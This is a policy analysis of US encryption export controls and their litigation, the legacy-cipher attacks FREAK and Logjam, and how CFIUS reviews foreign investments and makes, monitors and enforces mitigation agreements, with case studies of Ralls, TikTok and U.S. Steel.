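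The presumption can be overcome if the licensing system has strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required that the censor act within a short and definite time limit, that a judge hear the case promptly, and that the censor go to court and prove that the speech should be stopped. The export rules met none of these requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide, but the limit no longer applied once they referred an application to the President. Internal appeals had to finish only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. The rules also let officials refuse a licence on the vague ground that an export was inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests.

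Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was closer to supplying a tool than to making a speech, because most people who download it want to protect their messages and could not read the code. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case, without striking them down for everybody. One of the judges in the majority admitted that this objection had some force. The majority said that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. Its reasoning was mainly about procedure, so it left room for a licensing system with firm deadlines, clear criteria and access to a judge.

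On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the opinion was issued, the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, in an order published as *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The rehearing never produced a ruling on the old rules. After the new rules came out in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the original three judges to consider the effect of the changes, and in February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code on his website. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)* still calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

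Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a textbook chapter containing code but needed licences for the programs. A trial court ruled against him in 1998 because it thought source code was mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

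Junger's victory was smaller than people often suggest. The Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but it did not strike down the export rules. It said that national security might justify regulating code if the government could prove that the harm was real and that the rules would reduce it, and it sent the case back for the trial court to examine the new rules. This was the only appeals court ruling in the challengers' favour left standing after the three lawsuits, and no appeals court ruling against the licensing system survived.

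### Why the government gave way

Industry's pressure through Congress probably mattered most. The September 1999 announcement gave companies most of what they wanted from H.R. 850 while that bill, which had 258 co-sponsors, was waiting for a vote. By changing the rules itself, the administration kept the review and the power to tighten the controls again later. The change satisfied companies but not privacy groups, which kept asking for a law that a future president could not reverse. This suggests that pressure from privacy groups was not officials' main concern.

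The bill's supporters had not won, however. Two committees had written versions that would have kept strict controls, and the Rules Committee might have chosen one of them or none. Officials must have had other reasons for acting when they did. According to an article from CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank, the NSA had discovered that even countries with little technical skill were using strong cryptography. The agency was turning to breaking into foreign computers, which can get information without breaking the cipher, and it agreed not to oppose easier exports. Yet the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, was still opposing both bills in 1999. Both accounts could be true if the agency could accept a rule that preserved its technical reviews but did not want Congress to limit those reviews by law.

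The courts explain less of the overall change. The Ninth Circuit's ruling concerned scientists who published source code, while most of the money was in finished products. But the lawsuits probably influenced what the new rules said about published code. The administration's first draft had no exemption for freely available code, and officials added one in January 2000 after companies and privacy groups objected. The exemption also gave Bernstein most of what he had sued for, before another court could rule on whether officials were allowed to stop him from publishing his code.

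### Old export ciphers in 2015

The 1990s limits did harm long after companies had stopped needing to follow them. Web servers in that decade had to communicate with browsers sold abroad with weak encryption, so the software that protects web traffic included "export" settings. The National Research Council recorded that the 1992 agreement limited the public keys used for exchanging secret keys to 512 bits. Public keys need to be far longer than the keys of a cipher, such as a 40-bit one, to give the same protection, because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts on them. Many servers still offered the export settings in 2015.

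In March 2015 researchers described an attack they called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection secretly asked the server for an export-strength key, which several popular browsers accepted because of a flaw. The attacker could then break the 512-bit key using rented computers and read or alter the traffic between browser and server. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7 per cent of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

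A related attack called Logjam followed in May. It worked on Diffie–Hellman, another common method of exchanging keys, and did not need a flaw in the browser's code. Adrian and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), found that 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable, and that 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break a connection that used it in about a minute.

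These figures count servers that attackers could have exploited, not connections they broke. Software makers and website operators were also partly to blame, since they had kept settings that hardly anyone had needed for 15 years. But the settings existed only because the government had once insisted on weak encryption for foreigners, and by 2015 they exposed Americans as well. FREAK's discoverers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

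## How a CFIUS mitigation agreement is made and enforced

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, requires mitigation agreements before it clears some deals. These agreements generally have no end date, so the committee can stay involved with a company for decades. By contrast, an encryption company that passed its export review usually heard little more from the reviewers.

The law requires the committee to keep its cases confidential, including whether anyone has filed. Outsiders know about the agreements mainly from the committee's yearly reports to Congress, summaries of cases in which companies broke the rules, and an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. That audit, *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), looked closely at 19 agreements, though GAO warned that they may not be typical.

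### Which deals the committee can review

Suppose a Japanese electronics group wants to buy a small Colorado company that makes navigation sensors for airliners and the Defense Department. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act covers the purchase because a foreign company would gain control of an American business. It also covers some smaller stakes in sensitive businesses and some purchases of land near military bases.

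Most filings are voluntary, but the law requires one for certain deals involving critical technologies and for some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer. The Colorado deal may well require a filing because the sensors have military uses.

The parties can file either a full notice or a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days. In 2025 CFIUS assessed 140 declarations, 51 of them mandatory. It cleared 92, asked for a full notice in 36 cases, and told the parties in 11 that it could not decide from the declaration alone. The share it cleared fell from 78 per cent in 2024 to 66 per cent in 2025. The law firm Covington suggests in *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that investors from friendly countries filed more declarations because they hoped for easier treatment under the Trump administration,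 but these figures indicate that many of them did not get it.

Officials also look for unreported deals, using tips from the public, news reports, commercial databases and classified intelligence. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. This search makes it riskier not to report a deal. The committee first learned of one deal that the President prohibited in 2024 through a tip from the public.

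### From the first 45 days to the President

The committee has 45 days to review a notice after accepting it. If it needs longer, it can open an investigation of up to 45 more days. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government go to an investigation unless the committee finds that they will not harm national security. The committee can add another 15 days in "extraordinary circumstances" (Congressional Research Service, 2024). It did so twice in 2024 and eight times in 2025.

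If the committee concludes that no conditions would resolve the risk, it can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The longest possible case would therefore last:

45 + 45 + 15 + 15 = 120 days

Most deals don't get that far. In 2025 the committee cleared 67 per cent of them within the first 30 days for declarations or 45 days for notices, not counting days lost to government shutdowns. The shutdowns paused these deadlines for more than 120 days in total. The first lasted 43 days in October and November 2025, and the remaining days fell in two partial shutdowns in 2026, according to the dates in HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026).

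The parties can also ask to withdraw their notice and refile it, which starts a new 45-day review. They might do this if the Japanese buyer and the committee are still arguing on day 85 about who may enter the sensor factory. In 2025 parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices, nearly all during the investigation, and refiled 51 of them. In most cases the committee had told them that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions.

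The statutory deadline is therefore less strict in practice. A company that asks for more time has little ground to object to the delay, but officials sometimes prompt the request. Covington has seen them ask parties to withdraw and refile even when a deal seemed headed for approval.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The committee's regulations divide a security risk into three parts. The threat is the buyer's intention and ability to do harm. The vulnerability is whatever makes the American business open to harm, such as its access to secret designs. The consequence is the damage national security would suffer if the buyer exploited that vulnerability.

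The Japanese group may have no wish to hurt the United States, but the committee would also consider the group's ties to others, such as a Chinese partner that might want the sensor designs. It would then ask whether the Colorado company is the Pentagon's only supplier, and what would happen to aircraft production if the new owner moved the factory abroad. The committee examines the business as well as the buyer because even a hostile buyer can do little with a business that has nothing worth exploiting, and a friendly one might close a factory that the military cannot replace.

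Congress and successive presidents have given the committee many factors to consider, including supply chains, technological leadership, cybersecurity and Americans' personal data. This leaves it a lot of room to find a risk. But it must base any conditions on its analysis of the particular deal, and must consider whether an agreement would be effective and whether officials could verify and monitor compliance over the long term.

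Before prohibiting a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act to impair national security, and must judge that other laws, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, do not give enough protection.

### Why the parties sign

The government can block a deal, or unwind it years after the sale, unless the deal has the safe harbor that comes with clearance. This rarely happens. According to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026*, the President prohibited two deals in the committee's 2025 caseload, both of which had already closed, and the buyers had to sell.

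The committee can also impose temporary conditions on a completed deal while it decides. A buyer that dislikes the proposed terms can abandon the purchase. In 2025, the parties to seven deals did so after the committee proposed terms they would not accept or said that no terms would work. A buyer can also sue, and the Chinese-owned company Ralls once won a ruling on procedure, but a lawsuit may take far longer than a seller is willing to wait.

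This gives officials a strong position in the negotiations. The buyer and seller want to close the sale, while the government loses little from a delay. A Treasury rule of November 2024 strengthened that position by letting the committee set deadlines for companies to respond to its proposed terms. Gibson Dunn's *Proposed Regulations and Recent GAO Report Signal Increased CFIUS Enforcement* (2024) describes faster negotiations as one aim of the proposed rule.

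### What the agreements contain

Many agreements limit what a foreign owner can see. In one that GAO examined, the companies had to write a security plan to keep protected data from the foreign parent. Another required a policy on what the American company could tell its buyer. These limits can also cover technical information such as source code, an important subject in the government's talks with the video app TikTok. Some agreements separate the sensitive assets from the rest of the business. In one case, the parties agreed to move them into a protected subsidiary but failed to do so properly when the deal closed. CFIUS settled that case in 2024 for $18 million and a promise that the foreign buyer would sell its interest in the subsidiary.

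Seventeen of the 19 agreements in GAO's sample required the company to hire people who met specified criteria. One gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to live in the United States, be solely a US citizen, and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance. The government interviews candidates before approving them, and the FBI helps vet staff. A security officer handles daily compliance, while a security director sits on the board and checks that the company's larger decisions comply with the agreement.

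These posts are useful only if the owners keep them filled. At one company, the majority shareholders had all the independent directors removed, which left the company without a security director and stopped the board's security committee from functioning. The company paid an $8.5 million penalty in 2024.

Supply assurances are simpler. All four in GAO's sample shared two basic terms, which required the company to keep making a product and to warn the government about certain developments, such as a plan to change production. If the sensor maker signed one, the Pentagon could check compliance mostly by confirming that the company was still making the sensors.

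Eight of the 19 agreements required an outside auditor or monitor. An auditor checks whether a company complied during a past period, and a monitor works with it continuously. One company that had to replace certain software also had to hire a monitor to inspect the work on site and report to the government. Companies pay for these services, which saves public money but makes the inspectors depend on the company for their fees. The government therefore approves the candidates, and some agreements have rules on conflicts of interest.

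Agreements can also let the government approve a company's suppliers. When the Japanese firm SoftBank bought control of the phone company Sprint in 2013, U.S. officials gained the right to approve some of Sprint's suppliers of network equipment. The officials worried that a supplier could build equipment that could be used to spy on calls or shut down the network.

Some terms are much more modest. One company only had to state on its website that it had a foreign owner, so that customers could decide whether to trust it with their data. It failed to do so twice and paid $990,000 in 2023. The company had no compliance procedures or training, which may explain the failures.

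### Who checks that companies comply

Treasury assigns at least one agency to monitor each agreement, and since 2019 it has also assigned itself to every new one. The Defense Department monitors the most agreements, almost half of which concern supplies. Each agreement is supposed to have a compliance plan that names the responsible agency and says how and how often it will check compliance.

Sixteen of the agreements in GAO's sample let officials enter the company's buildings, inspect its records and computer systems, and interview its staff. Officials agree on an agenda with the company before a visit and often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Energy Department physicists. They talk to ordinary employees as well as managers. After one visit, officials told a company to revise a policy and its staff training. Officials probably won't catch a company determined to hide something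 during an announced visit, but they can find out whether employees know the rules.

The table compares the committee's last two years. Most of the figures come from its annual reports, CFIUS for 2024 and CFIUS for 2025. The 2024 totals for notices and investigations come from Covington.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Investigations | 116 | 114 |
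| Notices withdrawn | 49 | 61 |
| Notices with mitigation measures or conditions | 25 | 25 |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement or order | 16 | 15 |
| Agreements and conditions monitored at year's end | 242 | 234 |
| Agreements and conditions ended | 25 | 23 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |
| Penalties | 5 | not given |

Law firms give different mitigation rates for 2025 because they count different things. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) puts the rate at 12 per cent of notices, a figure that includes temporary conditions and conditions on abandoned deals. About 7 per cent of notices ended in clearance with an agreement or order. The lower figure better measures how often a company must meet government conditions after a deal goes through.

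### Too few people to watch

The number of active agreements grew from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022, and the agencies' staffing did not keep up. GAO found that each Defense Department case officer was responsible for about 27 agreements, although the department's goal was no more than 15. Energy Department officials sometimes declined to lead monitoring of agreements in their own field because they did not have enough staff. Delays in security clearances also slowed hiring.

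Treasury officials told the auditors that site visits should generally take place at least once a year, but that many agreements were getting one about every three years. The committee's 2024 figures match this, as it made 79 visits and was monitoring 242 agreements and conditions. In 2025 it made 40 visits and had 234 to monitor. At that rate, the average company would be visited once in nearly six years.

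Some of the differences behind an average are sensible, since an agreement to keep making a part needs less inspection than one that protects personal data. But officials had promised more visits. MLex (2026) reports that in November 2024 Paul Rosen, then the Treasury official in charge of investment security, described nearly doubling his department's monitoring team over several years. Covington attributes the drop in visits to staff losses, limits on travel and spending early in the new administration, and the growing number of other security programmes the same officials must run. The shutdown must have prevented some visits too.

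GAO also criticised Treasury for setting out to double its monitoring staff without writing down what the extra staff would do or working out how many it needed. The committee had no written process for deciding on penalties or for ending agreements that no longer served their purpose, and officials said that requests to end one typically took many months.

Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations and had carried out three by mid-2025, according to GAO. The agencies now meet twice a year to discuss staffing, and the committee has agreed to review agreements every two years to see whether it can end them. As of April 2025, Treasury had not finished its staffing analysis or gotten the other agencies to agree to written procedures for penalties.

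### What happens when a company breaks an agreement

Most violations are minor, according to Treasury officials, and they tend to happen early, while a company is still setting up its procedures. The monitoring agency usually starts with a remediation plan, which might include more staff training or new internal checks. It can also send a letter that records the violation without imposing a fine. If the company breaks the rules again, the committee can count the earlier violation against it.

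Officials say they generally save these letters for first-time, accidental breaches with little potential for harm. Some of CFIUS's published examples sound more serious. One company failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property, and another transferred assets to a company controlled by certain foreign persons, despite an order not to. The summaries give too few details to judge whether the committee was too lenient.

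In worse cases, the committee can require a company to file future deals for up to five years, or ask a court to order the company to comply. Its strongest power is to withdraw the safe harbor and review the deal again, which could end with the President ordering a sale. To do this for a breach of an agreement, the committee must first decide that no other remedy would be adequate.

Fines were small and rare until recently. The five penalties the committee has published for 2018 to 2023 total $3.04 million. The four it describes for 2024 total $87.75 million, almost 29 times as much. The annual report counts five for 2024, possibly because one of the four settlements involved several parties.

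The maximum penalty for a false statement used to be $250,000. In 2024 the committee fined a foreign buyer the maximum, $1.25 million, for five false statements that included forged documents and signatures. The November 2024 rule raised the limit to $5 million per violation, so the same five statements could now bring a $25 million fine. The increase matters most for false statements and small deals, because the maximum penalty for breaking an agreement was already the value of the deal if that was more than $250,000.

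### The T-Mobile penalty

The committee's largest penalty so far was $60 million, against the phone company T-Mobile US. T-Mobile, whose majority owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom, signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 because its merger with Sprint would leave the combined network under foreign ownership.

Treasury said that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile broke an important term of the agreement by failing to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. It said the company also failed to report some incidents of unauthorised access promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit any damage. The committee concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

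T-Mobile described the same events as much less serious. In a statement reported in Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), the company blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. It said these affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests and that the data never left the law enforcement community. It also said it had reported the problems promptly, which Treasury disputes for at least some of the incidents.

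The penalty was for weak protection and late reporting. Treasury does not say that a foreign government or anyone else abroad obtained the data, which may have stayed among police agencies. But the committee depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. Inspections are years apart, so if a company reports late, officials may not learn of a problem until it is too late to contain it.

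The committee can also be slow to act. In this case, it sent a first notice of penalty in 2023, about two years after the last violation, and settled in 2024. All its members must agree before it can impose a fine, and officials told GAO that reaching agreement delayed some cases and took a lot of staff time.

### The turn against open-ended agreements

On 21 February 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum called the America First Investment Policy. In it, he promised that the government would stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from countries it considers foreign adversaries, such as China. He called for agreements in general to consist of concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date, instead of permanent and expensive duties. He also promised a faster process for investors from allied countries.

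There is a good case for this, because officials can easily check whether a company has kept a promise to sell a sensitive division within six months, and they can close the file once it has. If the company instead promises to keep a foreign owner out of a database, agencies that already have too many agreements to watch must keep checking for as long as the owner remains. But some risks last as long as the foreign ownership does, and without a lasting agreement to deal with them, officials may have to choose between accepting the risk and blocking the deal.

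The figures have changed little so far. The committee used mitigation measures or conditions in 25 cases in each of 2024 and 2025, and it ended slightly fewer agreements in 2025. Covington puts the share of notices cleared with mitigation at 15 per cent in 2022 and 2023 and about 8 per cent in 2024 and 2025, so by its figures the decline came before the new policy.

The terms have not changed much either. The examples of conditions in the committee's report on 2025 are nearly the same as those for 2024, and still include annual reports, independent audits and approval of foreign visitors. They are only examples, so they do not show how many new agreements have an end date. The two-year reviews should help close old agreements, but the committee had already agreed on those reviews by February 2025 in response to GAO.

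The clearest change is at the Justice Department, which usually leads reviews of companies that hold sensitive personal data. Covington reports that the department sought mitigation in only 14 per cent of the cases it led in fiscal 2025, less than half its average rate over the previous five years. It has become less insistent on mitigation when a deal has no close tie to China or another country of concern. Separate rules on foreign access to Americans' data may also have made some agreements unnecessary.

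Treasury started a Known Investor pilot programme in 2025 to speed up reviews for trusted buyers. Investors supply detailed information about themselves in advance, so officials do not start from nothing with each deal. Covington gives the pilot a mixed assessment because taking part requires a lot of time and information and has not yet made reviews noticeably quicker or more predictable. Fitzgerald reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) that the full programme should begin in 2027.

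The new policy may make approval harder for some allied investors to get. If the Colorado company were the only qualified supplier of a sensor for an important weapon, the committee would once have usually accepted a promise to keep making it. According to Covington, some officials now argue that such companies should stay American-owned, even when the buyer is from an allied country. The Japanese group could therefore be refused even if it offered every assurance the Pentagon has accepted in the past.

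## How companies resist CFIUS conditions, and where agreements fail

Foreign buyers have tried to avoid the committee's conditions by staying quiet about a deal, delaying, abandoning the deal, lobbying and suing, sometimes several of these in the same case.

### Staying quiet, refiling and walking away

A buyer with no legal duty to file can close its deal without filing and hope that officials never ask about it. This saves legal fees and months of waiting, but the committee can still review the deal years later.

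In two of the best-known disputes, the buyers completed their purchases before dealing with the committee. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, without seeking clearance, and officials began asking about the purchase in 2019. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, reported its purchase of some Oregon wind farm companies only after the committee warned that the Defense Department would otherwise start a review itself. Presidents eventually ordered both buyers to sell.

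Buyers that do file usually seek more time by withdrawing the notice and refiling it. The table uses CFIUS's reports for 2024 and 2025.

| Notices | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 49 | 61 |
| Withdrawn, then refiled | 42 | 51 |
| Deal abandoned over security terms | 4 | 7 |
| Deal abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 | 3 |

Parties withdrew 23 per cent of notices in 2024 and 29 per cent in 2025. The long government shutdown in late 2025 probably caused some of the increase, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Chinese buyers filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but they drop out of the top three when the committee counts each deal only once, probably because many of their deals went through the process more than once.

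Refiling does not improve the buyer's position, because the committee can propose the same terms in the second round. Buyers abandoned deals over those terms in only about 2 per cent of notices in 2024 and 3 per cent in 2025. The true figure must be higher, because some investors drop a deal before filing when their lawyers tell them what to expect.

The committee can impose conditions even when the parties abandon a deal. In 2025 it signed agreements covering two deals that the parties had agreed to abandon, and it attached conditions to five other withdrawals that applied until the parties had ended the deal. Officials have reason to keep watching because a buyer may already have seen sensitive designs or hold some shares by then.

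### Ralls and the Oregon wind farms

In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies set up to build wind farms in north-central Oregon. Ralls was an American corporation owned by two Chinese citizens, both executives of Sany, a Chinese manufacturer whose turbines Ralls planned to install. Three of the sites were within seven miles of restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training and bombing practice, and the fourth was inside it. Ralls moved the fourth site at the Navy's request, but not far enough to leave the restricted airspace.

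In July, CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the sites. In August, CFIUS also barred Ralls from selling the companies until Ralls had removed everything from the land, including concrete foundations, and given officials ten business days to object to the sale. On 28 September, President Obama prohibited the purchase and gave Ralls 90 days to sell.

Nobody told Ralls what the danger was, so it had to guess which concerns to address when it answered the committee's questions and gave a presentation. Ralls said that dozens and perhaps hundreds of foreign-made, foreign-owned turbines already stood in or near the same airspace, and the government's lawyers conceded that there were some.

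The statute bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to prohibit a deal or the findings behind it. Ralls therefore challenged the procedure, arguing that the government had taken its property without the due process the Constitution guarantees. The trial court dismissed the claim, partly because Ralls had bought the companies knowing the President might object.

The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in July 2014. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, Judge Karen Henderson (2014) wrote that the bar on judicial review covered the President's final action but not the process that led to it. Ralls had owned the companies outright under state law since the sale closed, and the government could not weaken that ownership by warning that it might take the property later.

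To decide what process Ralls was due, the court looked at cases about groups that the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. In one, the court had held that a group must be allowed to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing access to a small bank account. Ralls stood to lose assets worth about $6 million, and the court held that the company was entitled to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to rebut it.

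The court did not review the President's judgement on security. The government did not have to disclose classified evidence or explain the President's thinking on sensitive questions. Its lawyers said the decision had rested on both classified and unclassified material, so Ralls could expect to see only part of the evidence against it. Henderson admitted that the court did not know whether a fairer process would have changed the result. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, before any court had tested the evidence.

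Most buyers may get less from the ruling than Ralls did. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) pointed out that parties generally file before closing, when their property interests are still contingent. A buyer that closes without filing therefore has a stronger constitutional claim than one that files first, but it risks having to sell a business it has already paid for.

Time is also a problem for anyone who sues. Under the deadlines in force in 2012, a committee order freezing a deal could last at most 90 days before it lapsed or the President acted. Henderson observed that trials and appeals routinely take more than a year. She allowed Ralls to challenge the committee's order after it had ended, because otherwise such orders would always expire before courts could fully review them. A later ruling helps establish the law, but it may come too late to save the deal.

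### What TikTok offered in 2022

CFIUS concluded in August 2020 that no agreement could adequately reduce the risks from TikTok, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American operations. Officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or secretly change which videos they saw. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so the new Biden administration could look for an alternative to a sale.

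TikTok's negotiations were unusually thorough. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, which had earlier heard Ralls's case, recorded TikTok's count of at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15 e-mail exchanges. TikTok made its final offer in August 2022.

TikTok offered to put its American operations under a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, and to let officials approve or reject the subsidiary's directors and key managers. The subsidiary would control "protected" data, such as passwords and most personal information, and could share it with ByteDance only under strict limits. But ByteDance would still receive anything users had made public and some other data, including encrypted telephone numbers and e-mail addresses needed to route traffic.

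The American software company Oracle would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code, including the code that recommends videos. The government could also order TikTok to shut down in the United States if it used unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data. TikTok said no other CFIUS agreement had a remedy this strong. Officials replied that the shutdown would only be temporary, and that they could not order one just because their own intelligence pointed to a threat.

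*Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* (2024), filed with the Supreme Court, described the safeguards in TikTok's draft agreement as unprecedented. They were unprecedented compared with the agreements that GAO audited, many of which relied on a security officer and occasional visits. TikTok began carrying out parts of the plan without a signed agreement.

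### Why inspection was not enough

Officials turned the offer down because ByteDance would keep some control and some American data would still reach China. They also did not trust ByteDance or the new subsidiary to comply in good faith, and doubted they could catch a violation.

The size of the software made this doubt reasonable. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that TikTok ran on about 2 billion lines of source code, which changed about 1,000 times a day, and that Oracle would need three years to review it. To finish in that time, Oracle would have had to get through:

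2 billion ÷ (3 × 365) ≈ 1.8 million lines a day

At the same rate, ByteDance's engineers would have made more than a million changes before Oracle finished its review. Oracle could have reviewed new changes and the most sensitive code first, but a hostile programmer would look for the parts that get the least attention.

Even a complete reading of the code might not have settled the matter, because officials thought some threats would not be visible in it. TikTok ranks videos with machine-learning models, and the rankings depend on the models' training data as well as the code. If the app shows fewer videos about a protest, a reviewer may find it very hard to tell whether somebody arranged this or users lost interest.

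American and foreign staff also worked on the same product. TikTok's witness described the US app as highly integrated with the global one, and engineers in China kept developing both. Strict separation would have meant rebuilding much of the business. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court recounted the government's claim that ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China to train the recommendation engine.

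The subsidiary's employees were supposed to be a further safeguard, but officials predicted that they would not resist pressure from ByteDance even if they knew the Chinese government was behind it. Nobody could prove or disprove this prediction, but it mattered because an agreement that outsiders cannot fully check depends on insiders to report violations.

### The 2024 law and the sale

Congress took over after the talks stalled. TikTok opposed the resulting bill by showing users a message urging them to contact their representatives, and a great many called. The Chinese government also lobbied against it. The House still passed the bill in March 2024 by 352 votes to 65, and President Biden signed the final version on 24 April. The calls may have strengthened members' worry about how easily the app could mobilise its users.

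The law banned distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. The President had to certify that a sale met this condition and ended any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was making progress.

TikTok argued in court that its draft agreement would have protected the country with less harm to free speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in December 2024, holding that courts should respect the government's judgement on whether Oracle's review would be good enough. The court also objected that letting officials shut down a major platform, as the draft did, would involve the government in running it, whereas a sale would not.

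The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. It assumed that the law burdened speech and applied a moderately demanding test, which did not require the government to choose the least restrictive option. The Court held that preventing China from collecting the data of 170 million users was sufficient justification. It relied on the public record and did not consider the classified evidence the government had submitted.

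The Court accepted a reasonable inference that China might use TikTok against Americans, based partly on Chinese laws that require companies to help with intelligence work. Officials did not have to prove that China had already done so. A company in this position has few arguments available, because its good record does not disprove a prediction about what a foreign government may force it to do later.

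TikTok had more success with the next president, Donald Trump. He had ordered a sale in 2020, but as president-elect he asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. After taking office, he repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. These delays lasted about a year in all, far longer than the single extension Congress had allowed.

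The sale closed on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture took over data security and the recommendation algorithm for TikTok's US app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. Oracle stores the data and checks the code, much as it would have under the 2022 draft.

The main improvement is that ByteDance no longer controls the company that Oracle inspects. The new owners have far less reason to hide something from the inspectors, and that matters more than how much code Oracle can read. But the venture licenses its algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, and ByteDance still runs parts of the business such as advertising and online shopping. This is hard to reconcile with a law that forbade cooperation on the algorithm, but the law left the President to decide whether the deal complied.

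### U.S. Steel and the golden share

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion including debt. Japan is a close ally and the steel was not secret, but U.S. Steel was famous, its union opposed the sale, and it was based in Pennsylvania, a state both political parties needed to win in the 2024 election. President Biden said in March 2024, long before CFIUS finished its review, that U.S. Steel should stay American-owned.

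The committee's members could not agree and left the decision to Biden, who prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025. The companies sued three days later, claiming that he had made up his mind for political reasons and that the review had been a sham. The Ralls ruling suited their case because they were challenging the process, not the President's judgement on security. No court ruled on the claim because the political situation changed before one could.

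President Trump had also opposed the sale during his campaign. In April 2025 he ordered a new review, and on 13 June he allowed the purchase if the companies signed a mitigation agreement. They did, and the sale closed five days later. The committee's report for 2025 lists one agreement, apparently this one, for a deal that a president had prohibited earlier that year.

The companies promised to invest about $11 billion in the United States by 2028. They also gave the government a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions but doesn't give it a normal owner's stake in the profits. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants. The government can also appoint a director.

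In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its works in Granite City, Illinois. It reportedly dropped the plan after the administration said it would use the golden share to block the move. An American-owned competitor could have made the same cut without the government's consent.

### Demands that have little to do with security

Critics argue that secret bargaining over a deal invites demands that have little to do with security. The U.S. Steel terms are a good example. The first factor listed in the statute for officials to consider is domestic production for national defence, so a promise to keep furnaces running is at least relevant. Promises to keep the company's name and the location of its head office are much harder to connect to national security.

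The statute's list of factors ends with any others that the President or the committee finds appropriate. Outsiders cannot read the analysis behind a particular condition or, usually, the agreement itself. TikTok's draft agreement is available in the *Joint Appendix* (2024), the evidence submitted to the Supreme Court, because the talks failed and the company went to court. Companies that sign have little reason to complain publicly about officials who will supervise them for years.

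Defenders reply that tailored terms save deals that the government would otherwise block. Nippon Steel's case also supports them, since its purchase of U.S. Steel was illegal in January but could be completed in June because of the agreement. Both companies evidently preferred accepting a golden share to losing the deal, which gave U.S. Steel's shareholders $55 a share and included a promise of new investment in its mills.

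But the companies' consent does not show that the terms were needed for security. A buyer facing a prohibition will agree to any demand it prefers to losing the deal, whatever the demand's purpose. Some of the agreements the committee signed in 2025 must have allowed deals that would otherwise have failed, but others may have added conditions to deals that officials would have cleared anyway. Nobody outside the government can tell how many fall into each group.

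The defence of these agreements is strongest when the terms address a specific danger that officials can check, such as a buyer's access to a database, and weakest when a president has already taken a public position and the agreement helps him change it. The U.S. Steel agreement is mostly of the second kind, although its production promises have some security value.

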